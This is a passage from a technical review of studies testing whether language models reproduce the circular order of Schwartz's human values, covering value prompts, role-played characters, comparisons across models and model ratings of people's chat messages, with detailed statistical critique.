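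| Method | Average error in alpha |
|---|---|
| No training on survey data | 0.40–0.63 |
| Training on single answers | 0.36–0.50 |
| Training on answers in sequence, with the earlier ones visible | 0.08–0.13 |
| The team's own method, which adjusts complete sets of answers | 0.03–0.08 |

The average human alpha for this questionnaire is about 0.57, so an error of 0.40 to 0.63 suggests that the simulated answers to items for the same value hardly agreed. Training on single answers barely helped, even though it made the distribution of answers to each question much more accurate. Letting the model use a respondent's earlier answers helped a lot.

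Huang and colleagues checked agreement within each value but did not test the correlations between values. Still, scores as noisy as the ones they found can correlate only weakly with one another, which limits what an untrained model could show about the circle.

Other simulated samples have the opposite problem, with correlations that are too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several of these studies, including one in which Shi and Haupt simulated philosophers whose answers correlated too strongly across questions. In another, Moon and colleagues found that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares models with people on correlations from the same survey, calculated across individual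 respondents.

Correlations between values can all be too strong and still be in the right order, for example when some respondents rate every value higher than others do. An overall measure of the correlations' strength therefore can't show whether the circle is present.

A single score for the whole correlation table can mislead too. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared simulated and real respondents on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. One baseline drew every answer independently, so its answers had no real correlations. Yet by a common measure, it matched the human correlations about as well as one half of the human sample matched the other half. This can happen when most pairs of questions in a broad survey are nearly unrelated, because a table of zeros is then close to the real table on average. The few strong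 correlations, which matter most for a theory like Schwartz's, hardly affect the score.

Kumagae and Kaneko instead measured how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. They expressed this as a ratio, where 1 means the simulated sample is as close as another human sample would be. On the World Values Survey questions, the six language models in the main test scored between 1.20 and 1.28, and the independent draws scored 1.16. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that copies the distribution of each answer and the correlation between each pair of questions, scored 1.04. None of the language models matched it under any setting, including the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the copula had the advantage of being fitted to the same people it was tested on.

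*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) replaces ratings with a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into piles by how well each one fits them, usually with a fixed number allowed in each pile. The study gives people and models the same 140 statements, organised around Schwartz's nineteen values, and compares the resulting structures. Fixed piles remove the general rating level but, like centring, force some correlations to be negative.

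### Current frontier models

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but on scales from work psychology. They gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, each with eleven details such as age, education and position, and asked every model to answer 68 items as each employee would.

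Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the human sample. The pattern of correlations between items made up a quarter of the score. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813, while a copula fitted to other employees scored 0.824. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than the expected noise, and no latest release scored higher by that much.

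The profiles may be part of the problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the same details in a regression to predict real employees' answers, and the forecasts were only 1.0% better than forecasts from the overall answer frequencies. If values are equally hard to predict from such details, a demographic prompt gives even a capable model little basis for simulating one person's priorities.

No published questionnaire study appears to have tested whether the frontier models of autumn 2026 reproduce the circular order of Schwartz's values. The closest is *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), which used value prompts on open models, the newest of which were Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

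## Why does naming a value in the prompt produce the circle, and what does that show?

Naming a value in the prompt makes a model's answers vary from run to run, whereas they hardly varied with the basic questionnaire prompt. If the model also raises the scores of related values and lowers those of opposed ones, the correlations between values across runs will follow the circle. Rozen and colleagues found this pattern in most of the models they tested. This is good evidence that a model can work out how a person with a given value would answer about other values, but much weaker evidence that the value guides what the model does.

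### How scores fall away from the named value

To find out why value anchors worked so well, Rozen and colleagues plotted what they call an anchored-score curve. They put the nineteen values in circular order, rotated each anchor's scores so the named value was at position zero, and averaged the nineteen rotated profiles. The named value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and values on the far side of the circle scored lowest. A sine wave fitted the curve well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

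Averaging removes the model's usual ranking from the curve. Each value appears once at every distance from the named value, so a value that the model always rates highly, such as benevolence, raises every point on the curve by the same amount.

But averaging can also make a crude pattern look smooth. If a model only distinguished two halves of a ten-value circle, and raised all five values in the named value's half by one point, the average rise would be 1 for the named value, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 at distances 1 to 5. A cosine accounts for about 97% of the variation in that curve, although the model has no order within either half. The disparities in the previous section are better evidence on whether models order the values within each half, since the value anchor scored between 0.10 and 0.23 and a map with only two halves would score about 0.6.

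Gemma 2 9B was the only model without a sine-shaped curve, yet its maps had some of the lowest disparities with the value anchor (0.10 and 0.11). Rozen and colleagues don't explain this, but the next calculation shows that a model can produce a good map without such a curve.

(The list of anchors in the preprint by Rozen and colleagues also seems to swap two labels. It describes power–dominance in terms of money and possessions, and power–resources in terms of authority over others. The two values are neighbours, so a mix-up would move only two of the nineteen profiles, by one step each.)

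### From one profile to every correlation

Suppose a researcher names each of the ten values equally often, and the model's answers depend only on how far each value is from the named one. Let f(d) be the rise in the score of a value d steps clockwise from the named value, and let f̄ be the average of the ten rises. The correlation between two values h steps apart is then

r(h) = Σ [f(d) − f̄][f(d + h) − f̄] / Σ [f(d) − f̄]²

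where both sums run over the ten positions and d + h continues round the circle. This is the circular autocorrelation of the profile, which compares the profile with a copy of itself rotated by h steps. The model's usual ranking doesn't appear in the formula, because correlations don't depend on average scores.

A model could follow its instruction perfectly by raising the named value by one point and leaving the other nine alone. The average rise is 0.1, so each value is 0.9 above its own average in one run out of ten and 0.1 below it in the other nine. For any two values, the numerator of the correlation is 2 × 0.9 × (−0.1) + 8 × 0.01 = −0.10, and the denominator is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. Every pair therefore has the same correlation, −0.11, and there is no circle.

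Suppose the model also raises the named value's two neighbours by one point each. Benevolence then rises when the prompt names tradition, benevolence or universalism, and universalism rises when the prompt names benevolence, universalism or self-direction. Like any two neighbours, they rise together in two runs, so their correlation is 0.52. Values two steps apart rise together in one run, so their correlation is 0.05. Values three or more steps apart never rise together, so their correlation is −0.43 even if they are directly opposite.

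If the profile is a cosine, the correlations are a cosine too, and fall all the way to −1.

| Circular distance | Named value only | Named value and two neighbours, equally | Cosine profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.43 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −0.43 | −0.81 |
| 5 | −0.11 | −0.43 | −1.00 |

The variation in all three columns comes from the prompt. The columns differ in which values the model changes besides the one named, and this is the part that depends on what the model has learned about how values go together.

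The correlations do not reflect how far naming a value moves the model's scores. In noise-free data, a model that moves its scores by a tenth of a point produces the same correlations as one that moves them by three points. At temperature 0, where runs with the same prompt are nearly identical, a very slight effect could therefore produce a convincing circle.

The correlations also don't show whether scores peak at the named value. They would be exactly the same if every prompt raised the value directly opposite the named one, so that a model told to value power scored universalism highest. The anchored-score curve rules this out, which is a good reason to report it alongside the correlations.

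A map leaves out even more information. Any profile can be written as a sum of waves that go round the circle once, twice, three times and so on. The correlations contain the same waves, each weighted by its share of the profile's variance, as in Browne's formula. Classical MDS, the oldest version of the method, keeps only the strongest wave in a two-dimensional map of such data. If that wave goes round once, the map is an evenly spaced circle in the right order.

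Very little knowledge is enough to produce the circle. If the named value rises by 1 point and its neighbours by 0.1, the correlations between values are 0.06 for neighbours, −0.15 at distance 2 and −0.16 at every greater distance. Without noise, classical MDS turns these correlations into a perfect circle. Noise in real data would easily disturb such a weak pattern, but we still can't conclude from a low disparity that the correlations keep falling beyond the nearest neighbours.

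The prompt design can also make the circle rounder than in many human samples. In the earlier model of leanings, naming ten values equally often is like recruiting respondents at ten evenly spaced points around the circle. The personal–social and growth–protection leanings then have equal variance and no correlation with each other, which produces an even circle. People's answers often have a much weaker growth–protection contrast, especially in less developed countries.

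### Ten value prompts on seven models

Yehudai and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the value anchors, repeated the test with different open models and longer prompts. They prompted each model to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of the ten values, and added a description of that value. The power prompt, for example, included status, prestige and control over people and resources. The models were Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) and Qwen3-235B. They answered the 40-item PVQ 100 times with each prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

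The score is one minus the Procrustes disparity from a human map, multiplied by 100. Across models and mixes of prompts, it ranged from 71.1 to 88.4, which corresponds to disparities from 0.29 to 0.12. The results table labels these scores as correlations. Correlations of that size between the maps would mean larger disparities, from 0.49 to 0.22. The text defines the score explicitly, so the smaller disparities are probably right.

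As a baseline for those scores, a map of the ten values that puts each of the four higher-order groups at a single point would score about 82 against an evenly spaced circle. Most of the averages in the next table are no higher than that. The best models, Mixtral and Llama 3 70B, both reached 88.4, so they probably reproduced some of the order inside the groups. The comparison is rough because the paper's description of its human data doesn't identify the sample used for the human map. Neither model size nor general ability predicted the score, and the two GPT-OSS models were among the three lowest on average.

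The team also varied how much weight each prompt had in the simulated population, because real people don't divide evenly into ten types. According to a 2020 study they cite, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value.

| Mix of runs | Average score over seven models |
|---|---|
| Each value prompt equally often | 79.4 |
| Human shares of dominant values, scaled up to 100% | 80.9 |
| Human shares, with the remaining 53% spread evenly over the ten prompts | 81.8 |
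| Human shares, with unprompted runs for the remaining 53% | 82.8 |
| Weights based on how well each prompt's answers matched human correlations | 78.8 |

Using unprompted runs for people without a dominant value gave the best score in six of the seven models. The exception was Mixtral, which did better with the scaled-up human shares. The second and fourth mixes give the ten value prompts the same relative weights, so the unprompted runs account for the entire difference of about two points between them.

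That gain doesn't necessarily mean the unprompted model resembles an undecided person. If its answers were constant and equal to the average of the value-prompted ones, adding them would shrink every variance and covariance by the same proportion and leave the correlations unchanged. The unprompted answers can help only if they differ from that average or vary among themselves. An unprompted model that leans towards benevolence and away from power, as most do, adds answers that strengthen the contrast between those two values.

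The last mix suggests a stricter test. To set its weights, Yehudai and colleagues took the runs for one value prompt at a time and correlated the ten value scores across them. The prompt names the same value in each of those runs, so any circular order in the correlations must come from the model's own variation. The paper uses these correlations only to set the weights and doesn't report them.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the structure. The benevolence and universalism prompts both mention people's "welfare", and several prompts list goals that also appear in the questionnaire's portraits. When a separate test, described below, reduced the prompts to the name of the value, the expected conflicts appeared less consistently, even in Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The descriptions therefore seem to help produce these conflicts, since a model given only a name has to supply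 the definition as well as its implications.

### Do the value prompts change other answers?

Yehudai and colleagues looked beyond the value questionnaire in two ways. First, they used yes-or-no statements about personality, politics, religion and ethics, with 50 statements for each trait or view. For each of the four higher-order values, they recorded how often the prompted model agreed with the statements for each trait. The agreement patterns for conservation and openness were negatively correlated, as were those for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Prompts for conservation and self-enhancement also produced more agreement with conservative politics than the other two did, as research on people would predict. These results support the opposition within each pair, but comparing four groups can't test the order of all ten values.

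They then gave the models five questionnaires or tasks about behaviour and personality. For each one, they correlated the ten values with the answers and compared the resulting table of value–behaviour correlations with one from human studies. The figures below come from the mix that includes unprompted runs.

| Task | What the model reports or chooses | Average correlation with the human table (×100) |
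|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | Keep 15 shekels, or give them to a partner and trigger a donation | 77.7 |
| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | How often it does each of 85 things | 72.5 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | Agreement with 60 personality items | 64.4 |
| Donation causes | Likelihood of giving to nine kinds of cause | 45.2 |
| Prosocialness Scale | How often it helps, shares and cares for others | 39.1 |

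These results show that a value prompt has effects well beyond the value portraits. The results also varied between models. On the Prosocialness Scale, Llama 3 8B scored −4.1, meaning its pattern was unrelated to the human one, while Qwen3-235B scored 60.4.

The paper marks nearly all the correlations as highly significant, but its test treats 100 bootstrap samples as independent observations, so drawing more of them from the same data would make almost any non-zero average significant. The human tables are uncertain too. The one for the charity game comes from 46 business students, and a correlation near zero in a sample that small has a standard error of about 0.15.

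Most of the behaviours in these tests are also self-reports. For example, a model may report that it often helps strangers, though it hasn't helped anyone. The Everyday Behavior Questionnaire also groups its items by the value they express. Even in the charity game, the model only states what it would do with imaginary money.

The models also answered the value and behaviour questionnaires independently. The two sets of answers agree because the models received the same prompt for both, so the agreement can't show that a model's priorities on one questionnaire influence its answers on the other.

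Another condition comes closer to testing that influence. Here the prompt didn't name a value. It showed the model a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in. For four models, the match with human value–behaviour correlations stayed close to its level with an ordinary value prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, scored 67.6 with the completed questionnaire and 65.6 with the prompt. The other three, Flan-T5-XXL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-235B, dropped below 20. (For Qwen the paper gives two different averages for ordinary value prompts, 68.0 and 56.4, so the size of its drop is uncertain.)

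The four successful models could therefore infer from a set of ratings how a person with those ratings would describe their own behaviour. This substantial ability may be all that a value prompt requires.

### Knowing what a value implies, or acting on it

Rozen and colleagues conclude that models have "a deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures", since no prompt told the models how to answer about the other values. They don't determine whether this understanding comes from the original training text or from later fine-tuning. Their conclusion is reasonable as a claim about what models know. People who only judge what the value words mean also reproduce much of the circle, and a later section examines whether the wording of the portraits produces part of it.

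A stronger reading is that the prompted model acts on a coherent profile, with the named value guiding its choices as a person's priorities would. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models' knowledge of values with their adoption of them. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four actions that express different values. Four models, from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families, answered every question under two instructions. One instruction was to choose the action that best fits a stated value, and the other was to answer as a person who strongly holds that value.

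When asked which action matched a value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. Two experts with doctorates averaged 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. The models' accuracy fell slightly when they answered as a person who holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement.

The paper calls this role-play resistance and treats it as a gap between knowing and acting. The similarity between the two results seems more important than the difference. A model can do well under either instruction by recognising which option matches the value, so the test gives no evidence that adopting a value involves more than that. The paper also reports drops of up to 10% on questions the model had answered correctly under the first instruction. But accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and can only fall, so ordinary inconsistency would also lower it.

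Without a value prompt, the models' questionnaire answers predicted their choices poorly. Ten models' average PVQ-40 scores for the ten values correlated at 0.32 with how often the models chose actions expressing those values. For 47 people, the correlation was 0.41. These correlations concern the ranking of the values, so they don't test the circle. They may be low partly because of the options themselves. All ten models made nearly identical choices (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and the average human choices correlated with theirs at 0.99, perhaps because the actions written for some values were better advice.

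Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models to state their attitude to a value and then to choose between an action that supported it and one that opposed it. The study covered 56 of Schwartz's narrower value items in 132 settings, which combined 12 countries with 11 topics such as work and health. The stated attitude and the chosen action disagreed in 14% to 19% of cases.

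The study's main measure, an F1 score from 0 to 1, makes the gap between statements and actions look larger. It combines the share of stated disagreements that the actions matched with the share of opposing actions that matched a statement. Scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini. But the models disagreed with only 20% to 30% of the values, and Shen and colleagues point out that random answers would score about 0.3 at the upper end of that range. Two unrelated sets of answers with 30% disagreement in each would differ in 42% of cases. Every model's statements and actions differed much less often than that, though GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below chance on F1 because it rarely chose the opposing action.

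Some mismatches may also arise because an action can be read in more than one way. One model rejected "social power" in the context of work in India, then chose an action in which the speaker makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The study counts this as endorsing power, but it also describes a manager's ordinary job. Stated values and choices do differ for some values and models, but these results don't show that the two are unrelated.

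A test of action would be more convincing if the model couldn't succeed by matching value words. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from prepared replies like those Song and colleagues later used. About 46 people rated how close each reply was to their own thinking, and a reply counted towards a value only if people who held that value more strongly rated it higher.

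The value linked to a reply here often differs from the one the text seems to express. When GPT-4o was asked to write replies that expressed a particular value, only about 11% matched that value in people's ratings. In two earlier collections of labelled texts, just 5% and 10% of the sampled items matched their labels.

The team then used prompts to steer GPT-4o towards individual values and had it rate the replies. When they steered it towards universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, that value's score rose more than any other. But when they steered it towards benevolence, the benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while the score for security, three steps away on the circle, rose by 1.08.

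Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Another possibility is that it can recognize caring language, but benevolent people don't prefer replies that sound caring. Either way, a prompt can produce an orderly profile on a value questionnaire and still move other answers to an unexpected part of the circle. GPT-4o only rates replies in this test, so the results don't show whether the prompt would change what it writes to a user.

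## Do differences between models, or between the roles given to a model, follow the circle?

Differences between models, and between the roles given to a model, partly follow the circle. Scores for openness to change clearly fall as scores for conservation rise, but the evidence is mixed for the other opposed pair, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The results so far don't establish the full order.

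These tests count each model, or each role a model plays, as one respondent, rather than each run of a questionnaire. Models differ because of how developers built and trained them, while the differences between roles come from what a single model has learned about the characters it plays. A circle could therefore appear across roles even if every model had the same values when playing no role.

### Thirty-three models and 21 prompts

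In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to replace Schwartz's list with one based on models' own language. They collected 123 value words from text that models had written and generated a question asking for advice about each. They put all the questions to 33 models under 21 prompts, which gave 693 combinations of model and prompt. Other language models rated the values expressed in the answers, and a principal component analysis grouped the 123 values into five factors.

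Ye and colleagues also scored the 693 combinations on Schwartz's ten values. The table gives the correlations with four of the five factors. (The fifth, rationality, correlates most strongly with universalism, at 0.47.)

| Schwartz value | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Social responsibility | Self-competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
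| Hedonism | 0.49 | −0.32 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Power | 0.16 | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Security | −0.78 | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Conformity | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Universalism | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The risk-taking column looks very much like the wave that the circle predicts. The correlations fall at every step from self-direction to security, the value directly opposite, in both directions around the circle. If the ten values were in random order, the correlations would fall steadily from highest to lowest in both directions in only about one in 1,400 orders.

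Most of this pattern, however, comes from the contrast between the three conservation values and the other seven. Separating the values into those two groups accounts for 88% of the variation in the column, while a cosine accounts for about 89%. Shuffling names only within the higher-order groups, as described earlier, gives 48 orders, and 8 of them produce an equally regular rise and fall. The column is therefore weak evidence for the order inside the groups.

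The correlations of self-direction and security with risk-taking are much better evidence that openness and conservation conflict. Given those correlations, self-direction and security must have a correlation with each other between −0.97 and 0.04.

The opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement has less support. Social responsibility correlates positively with benevolence and negatively with power, but it is unrelated to achievement, which is directly opposite benevolence on the circle. By the same calculation, the correlation between benevolence and power could be anywhere from −0.94 to 0.49. Self-competence, the factor closest to achievement, even has a slight positive correlation with both self-transcendence values. One reason may be that the models often express achievement as advice on careers and personal growth, and encouraging someone to take a challenging course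 doesn't put their success in conflict with anyone else's welfare.

These figures do not test the full circle, for three reasons. Ye and colleagues report how Schwartz's values correlate with their own factors, but not how the ten values correlate with one another. Some of the agreement is built in, because the risk-taking factor gives positive weight to the words "stimulation", "pleasure" and "autonomy" and negative weight to "conformity", "tradition" and "safety". Finally, 20 of the 21 prompts name a value, nearly all of them from Schwartz's theory, so much of the variation may come from the prompts, as in the value-prompt studies, and not from the models. The remaining prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. Correlations across the 33 models under that prompt alone would show how the models themselves differ.

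The circumplex that Ye and colleagues report is a circle of the five new factors. They fitted Browne's model without predicting an order. With one cosine term and every angle and noise level left free, the model has ten adjustable parameters. Five factors have only ten correlations, so a good fit would be little evidence that they form a circle.

They also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which none of the three sets of values fitted well. The CFI, which should usually be at least 0.90, was 0.23 for Schwartz's ten values, 0.56 for the four higher-order values and 0.68 for the new system. The team had assigned each of the 123 words to one of Schwartz's values by similarity in meaning, and this may partly explain why his values fitted poorly. Like other factor models of nested values, this one doesn't test circular order.

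### Causal graphs from role-prompted answers

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, studied which values change when another does. They used two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, and 17 values from a collection of psychological questionnaires. The list includes resilience, social cynicism and uncertainty avoidance, so it doesn't correspond to Schwartz's ten.

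Each model answered with no role and in 100 roles, each made up of a name, gender, job and personality type. The team repeated this while amplifying each of 25 features inside the model, which gave 2,525 sets of scores per model. The Peter–Clark algorithm then turned the scores into a graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values, removes the link between any two that are unrelated once certain others are held constant, and adds arrows where the remaining pattern implies a direction.

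Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ significantly from human ones. But their main reference graph contains no human data. GPT-4o generated it from a prompt based on Schwartz's theory. The theory describes which values are compatible, not whether one causes another, so the graph's causal arrows had to come from GPT-4o.

The team compared the graphs using new roles and questions. Whenever a value changed, they checked how often the values downstream of it in each graph also changed, and how often the other values did.

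| Model and source of change | Graph from the model's answers: downstream / other values | GPT-4o's graph: downstream / other values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% / 56% | 51% / 60% |
| Gemma, internal features | 57% / 51% | 43% / 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% / 47% | 45% / 50% |
| Llama, internal features | 74% / 46% | 49% / 55% |

The graphs built from the models' answers had some predictive power, but GPT-4o's graph did worse than no graph. The values it marked as unaffected changed more often than the ones it marked as affected.

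This is evidence against GPT-4o's graph but only weak evidence about the circle, because the measure ignores the direction of change. Schwartz's theory predicts that security should fall when stimulation rises, but a model whose security score rose with stimulation would get the same result as one whose score fell.

The arrows are also doubtful because the algorithm assumes that no unmeasured cause affects several values at once, and a role can be such a cause. If describing a character as an energy manager raises two scores together, the algorithm may link them even though neither influences the other.

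### Fifty characters per model

The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, by the Flowers Team at the French research institute Inria, tests the circle across roles more directly. Each of 31 open models, from 2025 or earlier, played 50 characters and answered the 40-item PVQ as each one. The team correlated the 40 items across the characters and made an MDS map from the correlations.

The stress of these maps ranged from 0.151 to 0.292. By the leaderboard's standards, 0.1 is fair and 0.2 is poor. The five best models all had 70 or 72 billion parameters and scored between 0.151 and 0.159, while four small models scored 0.288 or higher. A "dummy" entry, presumably random answers, scored 0.293.

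The larger models' answers therefore had a structure that random answers lack, but it might not be Schwartz's. Stress doesn't measure whether the values fall in his order, and the Flowers Team started every map from the theoretical circle. A label permutation test on the same 50 characters would be more informative, though with so few characters a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14.

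The team also fitted a factor model within each higher-order group. No model reached the usual minimum CFI of 0.90, and the highest was 0.845, from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Human answers mostly passed a similar test, but they came from a newer questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, and far larger samples.

### Two studies that measure something else

Zhang and colleagues have the largest sample, with 106 models, but their comparison with people, described earlier, mainly concerns value profiles. It doesn't test whether models that score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours. The models also clustered tightly, especially the closed ones, which makes a correlation across models harder to measure because noise accounts for a larger share of the differences between them.

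*Beyond Value Benchmarks* examines the structure among statements within one model at a time. For each of 12 models, the study used ten repeated rankings to place 140 statements in a three-dimensional space, then compared their positions with those in a space based on 35 people's rankings. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 matched the human positions best, each with a correlation of 0.37. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had no score because their rankings varied too little to produce a space.

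The human space comes from three viewpoints shared by different people, whereas each model's space comes from small variations between its own runs, so a low match might mean only that a model's random variation doesn't resemble human disagreement. The study also doesn't report correlations between Schwartz's values across the twelve models.

### Does one model count as one respondent?

Treating a model as a respondent assumes that its value profile stays much the same from one occasion to the next. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 21 models, all now old. Each model held a short simulated conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess before answering the 40-item PVQ. These topics should not affect anyone's values.

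When the models played no role, some kept their ten values in a stable order across topics, while in others the order was almost arbitrary. The average correlation between topics was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, but 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for its base version. One study of people aged 20 to 28 found a correlation of 0.59 over eight years. Eight years is a much harder test than a change of topic, so a higher correlation doesn't show that a model is more stable than a person.

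Later results also vary between models. Ye and colleagues compared 17 models' profiles on two very different sets of questions and found an average correlation of 0.87, but one early Mistral model scored only 0.19. In the ranking study, rewording the prompt greatly changed GPT-5.1's order of the 140 statements, with correlations of only 0.10 and 0.30 at the two temperatures. That check used only three runs per wording, but a model like this could give very different answers each time a researcher rephrases the instructions.

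Giving one model many roles can produce the equivalent of many respondents only if the differences between the roles last from one conversation to the next. A character who values tradition more than another does after a chat about chess should still do so after a chat about poetry. Kovač and colleagues tested this by having models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. The highest correlations between topics were 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people, both from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. In studies that followed human participants for two and eight years, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.66.

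Such instability weakens any test of the circle. If 0.43 is treated as the reliability of each value's score, and topics affect opposed values independently, a true correlation of −0.50 between those values would be measured as about −0.22.

Longer conversations made the problem worse. For Mixtral playing the Tolkien characters, the correlation fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43. The order of values within each character stayed stable, because the characters were drifting towards the same profile. Sixty roles therefore vary far less than sixty people would.

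Newer models do better on the leaderboard, where the average correlation reaches 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Both are also among the five models with the lowest stress. The circle is more likely to appear when a model keeps its characters distinct, whether or not the model has values of its own.

### How many independent models are there?

A researcher who compares whole models instead of roles has few cases. With 33 independent models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.18. In the earlier worked example, the correlations for neighbouring values and for values two steps apart differed by at most 0.25. With 33 models, a researcher could therefore detect a strong opposition but would often get the order of individual pairs wrong.

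The models aren't independent, either. The 33 in the study by Ye and colleagues include seven sizes of Qwen1.5 and five GPT models. Another six, from the Tülu 2 and Vicuna families, are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, which is also in the sample. The sample has roughly nine lineages in all, and with nine independent cases the standard error would be about 0.35. Even separate lineages are trained on much of the same internet text, and some developers train on the output of other companies' models.

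Shared training can exaggerate the evidence for a correlation, and it can also create one. If one developer trains all its models to be both cautious and kind, and those models make up a large part of the sample, security and benevolence will be correlated across the sample even though no other developer's models show the link. The 693 combinations of model and prompt don't solve this problem, since each model appears 21 times and each prompt 33 times.

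Researchers can reduce the problem by resampling whole model families instead of single models, and by checking whether the result holds when they leave out each family in turn. They would also need to give every model the same neutral prompt in several wordings and average the scores, so that the differences reflect the models more than the phrasing.

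## Does the order appear when a model scores the values in people's conversations and texts?

When a language model rates the values in people's chats, its scores for neighbouring values tend to rise together, and its scores for opposed values tend to move in opposite directions. On average, the correlation between two values falls as they get farther apart on the circle, as Schwartz's theory predicts. It is less clear whether this order comes from the people who wrote the messages or from the model that rated them, because the model learned the theory in training and can count the same remark as evidence for two neighbouring values.

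In these studies, people write the text and the model only scores it, so the results are not evidence about the model's own values.

### Ratings of 5,869 conversations

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that shows people which values they express with different friends, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen participants, with a median age of 19.5, contributed 79 chat logs from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. The system split the logs into 5,869 conversations, starting a new one whenever two hours passed without a message.

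The rater was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that the team could run without sending private messages to a company. For each conversation, it rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 (acts against the value) to 5 (expresses it strongly). If a value didn't come up, the model was supposed to answer "no data".

Koo and colleagues then correlated every pair of values across the conversations and averaged the correlations at each circular distance.

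| Circular distance | Pairs | Pooled | Within participants | 0.07 + 0.215 cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.126 | −0.099 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.189 | −0.168 | −0.15 |

The within-participant figures come from ratings centred on each participant's average, which removes differences in how highly the model rated people overall. Unlike the centring used for questionnaires, this lets a single conversation's average be high or low, so it doesn't force any correlations to be negative.

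These figures show whether one person's values rise and fall together from one occasion to the next, which an ordinary survey can't measure. One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. The model rated him higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led than in the other, and he attributed the difference to his role.

The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the cosine model from earlier in this report fitted to the within-participant averages. The constant, 0.07, allows for conversations in which the language model rates everything a little higher. The fitted curve accounts for about 96% of the variation among the five averages, with each distance weighted by its number of pairs.

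### What the averages leave open

A close fit to a cosine is weak evidence for the full order. The two-block structure described earlier has no order inside either half of the circle, yet a cosine accounts for about 98% of the variation among its averages, slightly more than for the real data.

The rank correlation between distance and correlation across all 45 pairs is no more decisive. Koo and colleagues give it as −0.54 in their main text, and as −0.553 (pooled) and −0.575 (within participants) in an appendix. A perfect circle would give −1. The two-block structure gives −0.53. Noise in the ratings would also pull a true circle away from −1, so the observed value fits either account. (The reported p-value, below 0.001, is hard to interpret because the pairs are not independent.)

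Individual pairs are more informative. The four strongest correlations between neighbours are:

- tradition and conformity, 0.61
- self-direction and stimulation, 0.50
- conformity and security, 0.48
- hedonism and stimulation, 0.45

All four pairs fall within conservation or openness, if hedonism counts as openness. Since the ten neighbouring pairs average 0.26 to 0.28, the other six must average only about 0.10 to 0.13, barely above the average for values two steps apart. Those six are achievement with power, benevolence with universalism, and the four links that join one higher-order group to the next. The data therefore fit two tight clusters better than a continuous circle.

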